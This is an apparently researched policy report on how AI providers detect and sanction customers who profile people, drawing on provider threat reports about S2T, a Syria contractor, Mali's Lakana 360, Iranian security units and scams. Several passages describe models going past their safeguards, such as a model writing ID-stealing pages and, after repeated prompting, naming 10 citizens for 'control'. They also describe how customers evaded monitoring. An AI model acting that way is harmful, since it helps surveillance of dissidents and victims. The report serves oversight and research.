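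A week's notice would give a recruiter who has overlooked the human review requirement time to fix the product, but the operator of a deanonymisation service could use that week to finish identifying people. At the $1 to $4 per attempt that Lermen and colleagues reported, $1,000 would pay for 250 to 1,000 attempts before the deadline.

Anthropic links its API warnings to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior" across a customer's account but doesn't publish the thresholds. If a threshold is a percentage of all requests, a popular dating app with a handful of stalkers might never reach it. If it is a fixed number of violating requests, a large, carefully managed app could reach it sooner than a small one built for stalking.

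As a first step, Google may email a developer to understand how they are using the API and discuss how to make that use comply. This gives Google some of the information that OpenAI's old review collected, but only after Google has noticed a problem.

#### Changed settings, throttling and suspension

Anthropic may apply more sensitive filters to customers who repeatedly break its rules, and remove the filters after a period with few or no violations. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers already flagged too many harmless requests about CVs. More sensitive filters would probably block more of these requests. This could leave a profiling product such as a recruitment tool unable to process CVs, which would have much the same effect as suspending it.

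OpenAI's mildest measure is to hold back a streamed answer, which normally appears word by word, until extra checks are complete. If the checks fail, no answer appears. Someone chatting with an app would notice the delay, but the delay alone would hardly affect a program that profiles 500 people overnight.

Throttling, which limits how much a customer can use a model, works best against products that make many requests. A watchlist of 25 people produces so little traffic that it might fit within the reduced limit.

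Deployers can impose the same sanctions on their own end users. Anthropic advises them to warn, throttle or suspend people who repeatedly break the rules, and to consider restricting users to a limited set of prompts. If one user of the dating app searches for the same woman 40 times in a month, the developer can see this in the app's records and stop it without waiting for the provider.

#### Bans

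A banned small firm can lose more than its profiling product, because the same account may run its other products. Google's ban could be the harshest, since it may extend to services outside AI. The *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a person's Google account. A freelancer who keeps client email and documents in that account would have a strong reason to answer Google's first message about a possible violation.

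### Appeals and customers who come back

All three providers let customers appeal. OpenAI asks customers to provide their account details and explain why the decision was wrong, and doesn't guarantee that a review will restore the account. Anthropic requires customers to log in to the banned account to find the appeal form, and currently warns that replies take longer than usual.

An appeal can supply facts that API traffic lacks. A market researcher banned for following the same 25 accounts every week could send the consent forms the panel members signed. For a small deployer with no account manager, the appeal may be the first time anyone at the provider learns what the product is for.

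Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 successful appeals for January to June 2025. That is about one appeal for every 20 bans, and about 3% of appeals succeeded. These figures cover every kind of violation and do not separate businesses from individuals, so they don't measure how often Anthropic wrongly bans a legitimate profiling product. The low success rate could mean either that most bans were correct or that reviewers seldom changed their minds.

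A mistaken ban can affect a whole business at once. In April 2026 a user called alpinisme reported in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that about 70 people at an agricultural technology company had found their Claude accounts suspended on the same morning. Each received an email that seemed to concern them personally, and they discovered that the whole organisation had lost access only when they talked to each other. The administrators had received no warning, and more than a day later they had heard nothing about their appeal. This is one customer's account and does not include Anthropic's side. Anthropic's current instructions let members of an organisation on hold request a review of the organisation itself.

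Guilty customers may not bother to appeal if they can open a new account, which is fairly easy where a provider asks only for an email address and a payment card. Identity checks make it harder. OpenAI, for example, lets each person verify only one account or organisation and may block those who attempt more. But this restriction only affects services that require the check, and a business partner could verify the next account. A banned developer can also move to another provider, which may not know about the ban.

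### YouTube-Tools

The best-documented example of an openly sold profiling product is YouTube-Tools, which launched in May 2025. About a week later, 404 Media's *Developer Builds Tool That Scrapes YouTube Comments* reported that the service, which cost about $20 a month, collected comments from across YouTube and used a language model to write a report on whichever commenter the customer chose. The developer claimed to have 20 billion comments from 1.4 billion users, which would be more than half of YouTube's users.

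The reporter tested the service on a commenter picked at random. Within seconds it found dozens of comments and produced a report linking the person to Italy, based on comments in Italian and references to Italian cooking and the Italian *X Factor*. Under political and social views, the report mentioned criticism of interviewers and of ideas about masculinity, but no overt political position. The inferences were fairly vague, and the report did not name the person. The model would have had much more material on someone who commented more.

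The developer, who claimed to be based in Europe and to have experience in open-source investigation, said the service was for police, private investigators and journalists. Its terms of service were stricter and allowed only licensed professional investigators and law enforcement. 404 Media got access with just an email address and a credit card, without having to prove a profession or give a reason for using the service.

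The developer said the company made "targeted" identity checks on customers who seemed to have an illegitimate purpose. When asked for an example of a removal, the developer described a client who signed up with a temporary email address and ignored questions about why they wanted the tool. The company cut off that client and reported them to Stripe, its payment processor. A stalker with a permanent email address would not have attracted attention in the same way.

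The case also shows a limit of vetting developers by their documents alone. A model provider that read the product's terms of service would have seen that they restricted it to professionals. The reporter bought a subscription and discovered within minutes that non-professionals could use it too.

#### Could Mistral have stopped it?

YouTube-Tools used a modified version of a Mistral model. 404 Media did not report whether the developer sent requests to Mistral's API or ran downloaded weights, the files that make up a trained model. The word "modified" fits downloaded weights slightly better, because anyone who has them can retrain the model. But a developer might also describe a model as modified if it was customised on a company's servers or just given a special system prompt.

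If the developer ran the model independently, Mistral would have seen no traffic and had no account to suspend. If the developer used the API, Mistral could have looked for the product, since its *Additional Terms* allow automated monitoring of use. The requests might have been quite recognisable, because each would probably have contained many comments by one person and asked for a likely location and political views in the same format.

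404 Media published no comment from Mistral, and no public report shows that Mistral acted against YouTube-Tools. It is unclear whether the service still operates.

Mistral's public complaint form is poorly suited to someone who found themselves in the database. Mistral AI's *Report Content* asks people who report a private chat to share it first, but a commenter profiled by YouTube-Tools would have had no chat to share. They could write to Mistral's legal department instead, if they knew whose model the service used.

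Cutting off the model would not have ended the service either. Customers could still have searched the comments without the AI summary, which the developer described as a way to save investigators from reading thousands of them. The developer's related tools for the streaming sites Twitch and Kick had no AI summaries. The Twitch tool monitored 39,057 channels, and the developer acknowledged that customers would use it to gather information on specific people. 404 Media saw evidence that communities devoted to harassment had used the developer's other tools.

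YouTube could act on its own grounds, because its rules restrict automated collection of its data. It acknowledged 404 Media's questions but gave no statement before publication. Discord, a chat service, had shut down a similar product called Spy Pet the year before.

### A product that uses its customers' accounts

GuardianTube AI is a Chrome extension that analyses people who comment on a creator's YouTube videos. Its Chrome Web Store listing advertises "deep behavioral scans" using Google's Gemini API, and "psycholinguistic profiling", which presumably means inferring people's character from how they write. The extension is meant to help creators spot spammers and hostile visitors and find valuable audience members.

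That purpose is much easier to defend than YouTube-Tools', and a creator has good reason to know who is abusing others in the comments. But the extension also seems to do more than judge whether a comment is abusive. Whether it complies with a provider's rules would depend on what it infers about each commenter, which the advertisement doesn't make clear. No public report shows Google acting against it.

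The product's design matters more here than its compliance. According to its description, also reproduced in ExtScope's *GuardianTube AI*, a user's API key never leaves the browser. This implies that each customer connects their own Gemini account. Google still receives the comments for its model to analyse, but from many separate customers rather than from one company.

Google could suspend one customer for misuse and leave the product running for everyone else. To stop the product entirely, it would have to recognise the same instructions across many accounts, or remove the extension from the Chrome Web Store, which Google also runs. A developer who put a similar product on their own website would not need the store.

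### The suspension of FoloToy

The Singapore-based toymaker FoloToy is a useful comparison, although its violation did not involve profiling. In November 2025, researchers at the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer group, tested its talking teddy bear Kumma, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The bear explained how to find and light matches, and it discussed sexual fetishes in detail when the researchers raised the subject.

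OpenAI acted within about a week of the report. "I can confirm we've suspended this developer for violating our policies," the company said, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) also linked the suspension to PIRG's findings.

AFP found from FoloToy's website that the bear was soon running on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Before the end of the month, Futurism reported that OpenAI's suspension appeared to be over. Customers could again choose OpenAI models for the bear, including the new GPT-5.1, and FoloToy had resumed sales after briefly withdrawing its toys.

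The suspension therefore interrupted FoloToy's use of one provider but didn't keep the toy off the market for long. It may still have worked as a warning, if the company fixed the problem before the toy returned to sale. A profiling firm could also switch providers, and it might have less reason to change its product, because its customers pay for the profiling that breaks the rules.

PIRG collected evidence simply by talking to the bear and recording its answers. Journalists can test a profiling product just as easily by asking for a report on a colleague who hasn't agreed to one, which would also establish the lack of consent. But they must first know the product exists, and a contractor who sells reports privately to three clients has no website for them to find.

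There is no publicly known case of a provider using its own monitoring to find and cut off a business that openly sells profiling, such as people search, background checks, candidate ranking or face lookup. This may still happen, because providers seldom name the ordinary customers they ban, and some of these businesses could be among the hundreds of thousands of accounts that Anthropic closes in half a year. FoloToy's suspension became public because a campaign group had already made its product a news story.

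### How well small apps follow the rules

The best evidence on how small developers behave comes from custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and can publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. Builders can also add "Actions", which connect the GPT to outside services. Unlike API products, custom GPTs have public listings, so researchers can collect and examine them in large numbers.

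*OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) summarises the rules OpenAI set for builders in January 2024. Among other things, builders could not ask users for sensitive identifiers or publish GPTs meant for romantic companionship. Builders who broke the rules risked a warning, restrictions on sharing, or exclusion from the store and from earning money there.

Some violations remained easy to find. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports that a search for "girlfriend" returned several chatbots labelled as girlfriends. OpenAI could have found them the same way, without reading conversations or judging anybody's intentions.

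*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions, using a language model to identify what data each Action collected. Nearly half of the Actions collected at least five kinds of data, and a fifth collected more than ten. Several collected passwords, which OpenAI explicitly prohibited. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed their data collection in a privacy policy.

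OpenAI required a link to a privacy policy when a GPT used an outside service, but it did not review what the link led to, according to *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025). Of the 109 outside domains in that study, 92 had a policy that the researchers could open. One GPT had a placeholder address in the field. *Do No Harm?* (2026) found that only 73 (43%) of 170 medical GPTs with Actions had an accessible policy. Seven GPTs linked to a policy for something unrelated. The two results are not directly comparable because one study counted domains and the other counted GPTs.

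These studies measured what small apps collect from their own users, so they can't show how many apps profile other people. They do suggest that many small builders ignore or misunderstand a rule when nobody checks their work.

Compliance among API products could be better or worse than among custom GPTs. API developers pay for every request and may be more professional than somebody who sets up a GPT in an afternoon. But OpenAI hosts custom GPTs and their public listings itself, whereas an API customer can advertise a product anywhere without telling OpenAI. Researchers repeating these studies on API products would have no store to search, so they would have to find the products one at a time, and they often couldn't tell which company's model a product used.

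## Which profiling operations have providers caught?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports describing misuse they found and accounts they banned. These reports are the most detailed public evidence of what providers catch, but few of the cases resemble a dating-safety app or a recruitment tool. Most of the customers involved worked for governments or appeared to, and most of the others were criminals.

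The table lists the main cases that involve profiling individuals. The providers do not explain how they first noticed any of them.

| Case | Provider and report date | Who was responsible, according to the provider | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2T platform | Anthropic, September 2026 | The company S2T, or someone acting for it | Pilot stage |
| Uyghurs in Syria | Anthropic, September 2026 | A contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | In contact with targets |
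| Stolen browser data | Anthropic, August 2025 | An unnamed user of a Russian-speaking hacking forum | Demonstrated on the forum |
| Peer Review | OpenAI, February 2025 | People "likely" in China | Code existed, but its use is unknown |
| Monitoring plans and questions about critics | OpenAI, October 2025 | People apparently linked to Chinese government bodies | Proposals and individual searches |
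| Date Bait | OpenAI, February 2026 | Scammers "very likely" in Cambodia | Apparently taking money from victims |
| Monitoring "key persons" | OpenAI, June 2026 | People "likely" in China | A concept |

### The surveillance company S2T

The case discussed earlier, in which a customer profiled people from batches of about 25 posts, is the one most like an ordinary commercial product. Anthropic attributes it to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace or someone acting for it. S2T appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools.

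Claude gave a confidence rating with each estimate of location, political leaning and demographic group. The six groups were urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural. They overlap (a young soldier in a city would fit three), so they look more like a client's list of audiences than a careful description of a population. The finished briefings support that reading, since they broke down opinion by Gulf nationality and recommended counternarratives, or messages to counter the opinions found.

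Claude also wrote posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for invented people, some supporting the Iranian government and some opposing it. Anthropic counted more than 255 invented accounts. It does not believe that anyone had used them yet, but suspects that S2T was stockpiling them for later use. However, Anthropic's list of indicators describes the account names as part of a "synthetic training corpus", meaning invented data for training or testing software. S2T may therefore have wanted some of this material to test its own classifier, whether or not it also planned to use the accounts.

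Anthropic gives no confidence level for naming S2T, although it does for several other cases in the same report. The main evidence it has published is the comparison with a leaked S2T brochure, which the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found in Colombian military files. The services in the brochure included creating fake accounts, using them to enter private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, copying the member lists, and then phishing and breaking into devices. Anthropic saw activity resembling the early steps but could not confirm the later ones.

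Other surveillance companies also analyse social media and run fake accounts, so the resemblance alone would not identify S2T. Anthropic probably has account details it hasn't published. It says its findings independently corroborate the journalists' investigation, but they do so only if Anthropic could identify S2T without the brochure.

Anthropic found no sign of phishing or infiltration before it stopped the operation. If any posts in the batches were real, Claude had already profiled the people who wrote them. S2T does not appear to have responded publicly. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) described the platform without naming the company.

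### A contractor profiling Uyghurs in Syria

In the same report, Anthropic describes a customer who used Claude to recruit informants in Syria. The customer targeted people who might have access to armed units of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in north-west China. The units had recently joined the new Syrian army, and China regards them as terrorists.

The customer had copied messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, using software separate from Claude. Claude then matched identities across platforms, mapped who was connected to whom, and looked for people who might be open to an approach because of money problems, separation from their families or disillusionment. The customer was particularly interested in people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that only someone coordinating with China's domestic security services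 could use those relatives as leverage.

Claude also drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived, because the customer did not speak Arabic. It scored people on how approachable they were and played an expert who checked the deception for mistakes. It refused several requests, including help with covert interrogation and with creating large numbers of fake personas. The operation had still gone well beyond profiling before Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic does not say whether anybody took the money offered and became an informant.

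Anthropic describes the operation as aligned with the Chinese government, but has only low confidence that the customer was a contractor rather than a state security agency itself. The customer worked in Chinese, and their interests matched those of Chinese state security. They also used Claude to write tenders and brochures for surveillance platforms intended for government bureaus. This points to a contractor, since an agency has little reason to write sales brochures for its own government. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of Anthropic's report and objected to smears against the country, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations* (2026).

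### Profiles of crime victims

#### Stolen browser data

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) includes a case of profiling with no apparent link to a government. Criminals use malware called a stealer to copy passwords, browsing records and other files from infected computers, then trade the logs. One person connected Claude to such logs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving a model access to files and tools.

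The system sorted the websites each victim had visited into categories, such as social media, games and "dark". It then counted the visits and ranked the victim's interests. A criminal could use the profile to decide whom to attack first and what kind of message might fool them.

The person demonstrated the system on a Russian-speaking hacking forum. Anthropic watches such forums, so it may have found the case there. It could also have recognised the data, because stealer logs contain files with standard names, such as `UserInformation.txt`, and few customers apart from security researchers would send them. Having such recognisable data made the case more like malware than like most profiling. Anthropic does not name the person or say whether anybody used the profiles against a victim.

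#### Date Bait

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, which OpenAI calls Date Bait, against men in Indonesia. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. This is the only case in the table where the provider specifically mentions an API customer.

The scam began with social media adverts for a fake dating service, which led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. On Telegram, staff and automated messages then persuaded victims to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers called the final and largest payment the "kill". They estimated how much they could take from each victim and used ChatGPT to put the estimates into daily reports, alongside the victim's identity, status and assigned staff.

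In these reports, the scammers scored each victim and updated the score as the scam progressed, which are two of the profiling tasks described at the start. Sales software similarly estimates how much a customer is likely to spend. Someone who saw only the columns of names, amounts and staff might have mistaken the reports for an ordinary sales dashboard.

The case may not show that OpenAI detected profiling in API traffic. The scammers produced the reports with ChatGPT and seem to have used the API for the automated conversations. OpenAI may have caught the API customer because of the scam messages or a link to the ChatGPT accounts.

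OpenAI considers it very likely that the scammers were in Cambodia. Some users said they were scam workers there, for example when they asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The operation was already running when OpenAI banned it. The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures, which could be exaggerated because some came from staff reporting to their supervisors.

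### Monitoring tools planned with ChatGPT

In most of OpenAI's other cases, people used ChatGPT to plan, sell or repair surveillance tools. If the tools ever worked, they probably ran on other companies' models.

#### Peer Review

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts that wrote sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool read posts on sites such as X, Facebook and Reddit, looked for calls to attend protests about human rights in China, and sent its findings to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

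Another account in the group used ChatGPT to debug code that seemed to belong to the tool. OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on OpenAI's models. The code referred most often to a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and to Ollama, a program for running such models on a user's own computer. OpenAI could therefore see people selling and debugging the tool, but not the people it was supposed to profile.

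OpenAI judged that the accounts probably came from China, partly because the users wrote in Chinese during mainland business hours. The evidence of government clients is weaker, because it comes from sales pitches that OpenAI could not verify and in which the supplier may well have exaggerated how many embassies read its reports.

#### The October 2025 cases

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes several more users who seemed to have links to Chinese government bodies. One wanted promotional material and project plans for a "probe" that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Neither user had ChatGPT do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm whether anyone used the tools.

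Two other users asked ChatGPT to identify people. One wanted to know who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and the other wanted the names of the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT found only public information, which did not include the answers.

Of the published cases, these two requests most resemble those that customers of a people-search product might make. A newspaper reporter could also ask who funds an anonymous political account, so the apparent link to a government probably mattered more to OpenAI's decision than the wording of the question. OpenAI would usually know less about the end user of a deployer's product, which would make the same judgement harder.

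#### The June 2026 concept

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) is mainly about propaganda. The users it describes generated comments and cartoons criticising American technology policy, and these then appeared on X. They also asked ChatGPT to propose a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos and send alerts.

ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not explain how to collect it for surveillance. OpenAI inferred a connection with China's public security system from the users' vocabulary and interests, which included petitioners, protests and police incidents. OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

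The cartoons and comments were public, so investigators could look for them on X. The surveillance concept left no public trace, and OpenAI may have discovered it only because the same people were also running a visible propaganda campaign.

### What gave the customers away

Many of these customers revealed their purpose in what they typed or uploaded. The Syria customer had Claude write surveillance tenders for government clients, and the Date Bait scammers used the word "kill". A Peer Review user had ChatGPT write what looked like an end-of-year performance review, which mentioned phishing emails sent for clients in China. Providers may have found some of these accounts another way and read the documents only afterwards, but the documents clearly helped them establish what the customers were doing and for whom.

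OpenAI has also used details of language to infer where users were. In February 2026, it described accounts that had asked for information about people in the United States and drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Hong Kong, and OpenAI took this as a sign that they were on the mainland.

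Much of the revealing material was office work related to the profiling. Someone who uses a chat assistant for sales pitches, staff reviews and tax questions gives the provider a fairly full picture of their job, whereas a deployer's software normally sends only the requests its product needs. The market researcher and the watchlist builder compared earlier would be much easier to tell apart if each had also asked Claude to write a brochure. The published cases are therefore better evidence of what providers can learn from a person's conversations than from an automated product.

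Small deployers also do office work. A lone developer may use the same provider's models to write code, design the website and draft the adverts, any of which could reveal the product's purpose. But a brochure for tenant background checks describes a familiar kind of business. It contains no reference to state security or a "kill", and it may not indicate whether the tenants consented.

Customers who hide their purpose are less likely to be caught and so less likely to appear in a report. The published cases would probably include many careless customers even if most offenders were careful, so they are also not good evidence that people who profile others are usually careless.

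#### Looking for combinations of tasks

Three researchers at the Citizen Lab, which investigates digital threats to civil society, argue that providers should look for a combination of social media monitoring, geolocation, profiling of people's vulnerabilities and inference of political leanings, rather than depend on obvious words associated with repression. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises their October commentary on Anthropic's September report.

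The method would suit the two September cases well. S2T's requests combined social media analysis with location and political leaning, and the Syria customer also looked for vulnerabilities. Looking for this combination would also work when a customer writes neutral instructions and never names a government.

The combination of location and political leaning is less useful for detecting profiling by small deployers, because it is a sign of political repression and much of the profiling by small businesses would have other aims. The market researcher in the earlier example also estimated both from social media posts, and might trigger the same alarm. A tenant-screening firm might never ask about politics, and a stalker who looks up one former partner may need only a location.

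### How investigators found other cases

In its August 2025 report, Anthropic does explain how it found several operations that did not centre on profiling:

- **Clustering:** Clio, the system that groups similar conversations, led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking developer who was writing malware through claude.ai, the API and Anthropic's coding tool.
- **Known infrastructure:** automated checks banned two accounts opened by a North Korean hacking group before they had sent any prompts. The group had used internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already published, and it abandoned its other two accounts.
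- **Threat hunting:** investigators who were searching for misuse found a Chinese-speaking hacker whose campaign against organisations in Vietnam lasted nine months.
- **Shared reports:** public reporting and private exchanges of information led Anthropic to North Koreans who were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false pretences.
- **An outside researcher:** a lead from an independent researcher brought Anthropic to a Telegram bot for romance scammers, which had more than 10,000 users a month.

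The Clio case is encouraging because it involved a single developer, the kind of rare behaviour that Tamkin and colleagues had warned Clio was not useful for finding. But malware is easier to recognise than profiling, so Clio might not do as well with a background-check product. Checking for known infrastructure helps only against people whom somebody has already caught. The addresses of a small business using a provider for the first time won't be on any published list of suspicious ones.

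The Telegram bot most resembled a small deployer's product. It was open to the public, used several companies' models, and advertised Claude for writing messages with "high EQ" (emotional intelligence). It was also the one that an outsider brought to Anthropic's attention, just as PIRG's tests alerted OpenAI to FoloToy's bear, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

Anthropic also learned of one surveillance target by accident. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's claim that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. The forwarded material included surveillance footage of a person someone was tracking. The user who had obtained the footage was probably connected with the Chinese military and presumably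 believed only a Chinese company would receive it.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it found several influence operations through "internal investigations". One involved people working for media outlets of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. They collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people in Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of individuals. This is one of the few published cases of profiling by a non-governmental political organisation. Anthropic doesn't say what started the investigations, which could have been a classifier's warning, a suspicious cluster or an investigator's hunch, so the case is little evidence of which detection method worked.

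### Why these cases say little about small deployers

Providers have caught people who work alone or in small teams. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI increasingly lets individual government employees and contractors automate work that once took teams of analysts. Besides the Syria contractor, the September report covers state-security work in Mali, Iran and China. A single consultant built the Malian system. The surveillance cases all involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable or Mythos.

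A contractor of this kind fits the definition of a small deployer but is quite different from a two-person firm that screens tenants. The contractor works for a state, and the targets are often dissidents or minorities whom that state is already known to pursue, so investigators can look for those targets. They have no comparable list of people whom an unscrupulous landlord, recruiter or former partner might want to profile.

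The September report also includes small commercial operators who came to Anthropic's attention for other reasons, namely politics and weapons. The customer who produced fake grassroots political posts in Kenya used the same template to advertise retail brands. A group of probable freelancers in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones, although they used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

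#### How publication distorts the picture

Even if providers caught small deployers as often as state-linked operations, their reports would probably contain far more about the latter. The expected number of published cases of a given type is

$$\text{published cases} = N \times d \times p$$

Here N is the number of customers breaking the rule, d is the share of them that the provider catches, and p is the share of those caught whose cases it publishes. Outsiders see only the result and don't know N or p, so they can't work out d. The table illustrates this using invented figures.

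| | State-linked operations | Small deployers, often caught | Small deployers, seldom caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers breaking the rule | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share caught | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Number caught | 50 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Share of caught cases published | 20% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Expected published cases | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first two columns the provider catches half the offenders, but it publishes 20 times as many state-linked cases. The last two columns give the same expected number of published cases, although the provider catches ten times as many small deployers in one as in the other. A reader who found ten state-linked cases and no small businesses in a report could not tell which of those last two columns was closer to the truth.

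Providers probably do publish very different shares of the cases in the two groups. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Those criteria favor publishing a government surveillance system over another tenant-screening tool that lacks proper consent. OpenAI likewise describes its October 2025 study as a "limited snapshot" of how people in that setting use AI, based on a selection of the accounts it had banned.

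Providers may also hesitate to name an ordinary business. Wrongly accusing a small company of illegal surveillance could ruin it and lead to a lawsuit, and a provider gains little from warning the industry about a firm with 30 customers. A provider might publish such cases without names, but even a short account takes investigators' time.

Citizen Lab researchers caution in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* that Anthropic's report reflects only what one company could detect over a short period. They think OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may encounter similar operations, but outsiders can't assess how common these are at each company without a standard form of reporting. A company that publishes many cases may have more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

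#### Are small deployers easier to catch?

The detection rates probably differ too, though it isn't obvious in which direction. Providers often have extra clues about state-linked customers. Many in the published cases used VPNs to reach a service unavailable in their country. Some used their governments' terms for dissidents, and other companies and security researchers were already tracking some of the groups. A recruitment firm in London has no need to hide its location, and nobody is likely to be tracking it.

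On the other hand, professional intelligence workers may be better at hiding. They can split a job among several accounts and run the most sensitive parts on a model on their own machines. A small business is more likely to use one account, pay with its own card and have a website advertising what it sells. A provider that looked for such businesses might easily find many, especially those that don't realise they are breaking a rule.

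A provider could measure the difference by asking outside testers to open ordinary accounts and build several profiling products, some permitted and some forbidden, without telling its monitoring staff. The share of forbidden products that the provider caught would estimate d, and the permitted ones would show how often it wrongly suspected a legitimate business. To avoid harming anyone, the testers could profile volunteers, as Chen and colleagues did.

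## Where has enforcement failed or come too late?

Catching a customer does not always stop the profiling. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes several operations that were already daily routine when it banned them, and one that had already produced a working product that the ban could not affect. Anthropic also admits that Claude sometimes helped when it should have refused. Nearly all of these customers worked for states rather than ordinary businesses.

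### Lakana 360

The clearest failure is in Mali, where a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to design and write a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. Anthropic says the platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise people by their voices when they change SIM cards. It also flags anyone who uses encryption or a VPN, infers secret meetings, and matches people against the national biometric register.

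A consultant's platform lets an intelligence officer enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by a language model. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of the records involved, and the consultant designed the platform to avoid that requirement. By default, the component that writes dossiers does not require a warrant, and it keeps its data indefinitely. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

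Claude helped to build the software but did not analyse the people in it. A model running on the platform's own machines writes the dossiers. When Anthropic banned the account, the consultant could no longer use Claude for engineering work, but the intelligence service still had the software. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) notes that Anthropic could not disable the app. Mali's government does not appear to have responded publicly.

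A provider can affect a product like this only while someone is building or changing it. OpenAI was in a similar position with the Peer Review tool, which seemed to run on an open-weight model. The ban may still weaken Lakana 360 over time, because software that depends on three mobile networks needs repairs whenever the networks change. But the intelligence service could hire another engineer, or the consultant could use another company's model.

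A small deployer who had Claude write a tenant-screening tool to run on an open-weight model would be much harder to notice. Few customers need software that intercepts phone calls, whereas a background-check tool mostly reads web pages and fills in a form.

### Refusing to profile people but writing the software

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units that it associates, with high confidence, with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit, which had seven departments and offices across the provinces, claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The other worked from the city of Qom. Both sent what they collected to a central system called Arman, where each person's file contained a national ID number, beliefs, criminal record, social media accounts and an "action" tab.

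Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiles and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. The Qom unit used Claude to build several tools:

- a program for identifying the people behind messaging accounts
- another program that linked phone numbers to identities
- a fake web page that tricked people into entering their national ID numbers
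- a Firefox extension disguised as a prayer-times tool, which a member of the unit used to collect social media users' identities in bulk

The refusals probably protected few people. Once the extension worked, the unit could identify users in bulk without asking Claude about any of them.

The other unit used Claude to build a web interface for Arman. It also analyzed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Choosing whom to watch is a form of profiling, so Claude's refusals did not cover all the analysis either. Anthropic does not publish the request, but it may have resembled a marketing agency's question about which accounts are most influential in a network.

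Ambiguity explains some of these failures, since a web interface for Arman needs much the same search boxes and personal details as customer-management software. But a page for stealing national ID numbers or an extension that secretly collects identities has hardly any lawful use. Claude should have been able to recognise both from the code and the request, unless the users split up or disguised the work.

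Another Iranian customer in the report was building spyware to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from this customer, but the safeguards were less consistent in later sessions. A second Iranian customer used Claude to design parts of a mass-surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. A third built an automated tool that gathered public information about hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, starting from an existing list of targets. Anthropic mentions no refusals in the last two cases, though there may have been some.

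### Refusals that gave way or never came

Anthropic found three linked operations in China engaged in "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. One user, apparently a student at a police academy, asked Claude to produce a weekly stability maintenance report. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named 10 private citizens as targets for "control". The measures included stopping people from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning, and closely monitoring their movements and communications. Anthropic does not say whether the police acted on the guidance.

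Claude's first refusal was correct, but the user could keep trying. Suppose that a model refuses a forbidden request 90% of the time and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, because a user may learn from each refusal, or a model may become more cautious as a conversation goes on. Still, a refusal rate based on single requests can greatly overstate how well a model resists a persistent user, so Anthropic's tests with longer conversations are a better guide.

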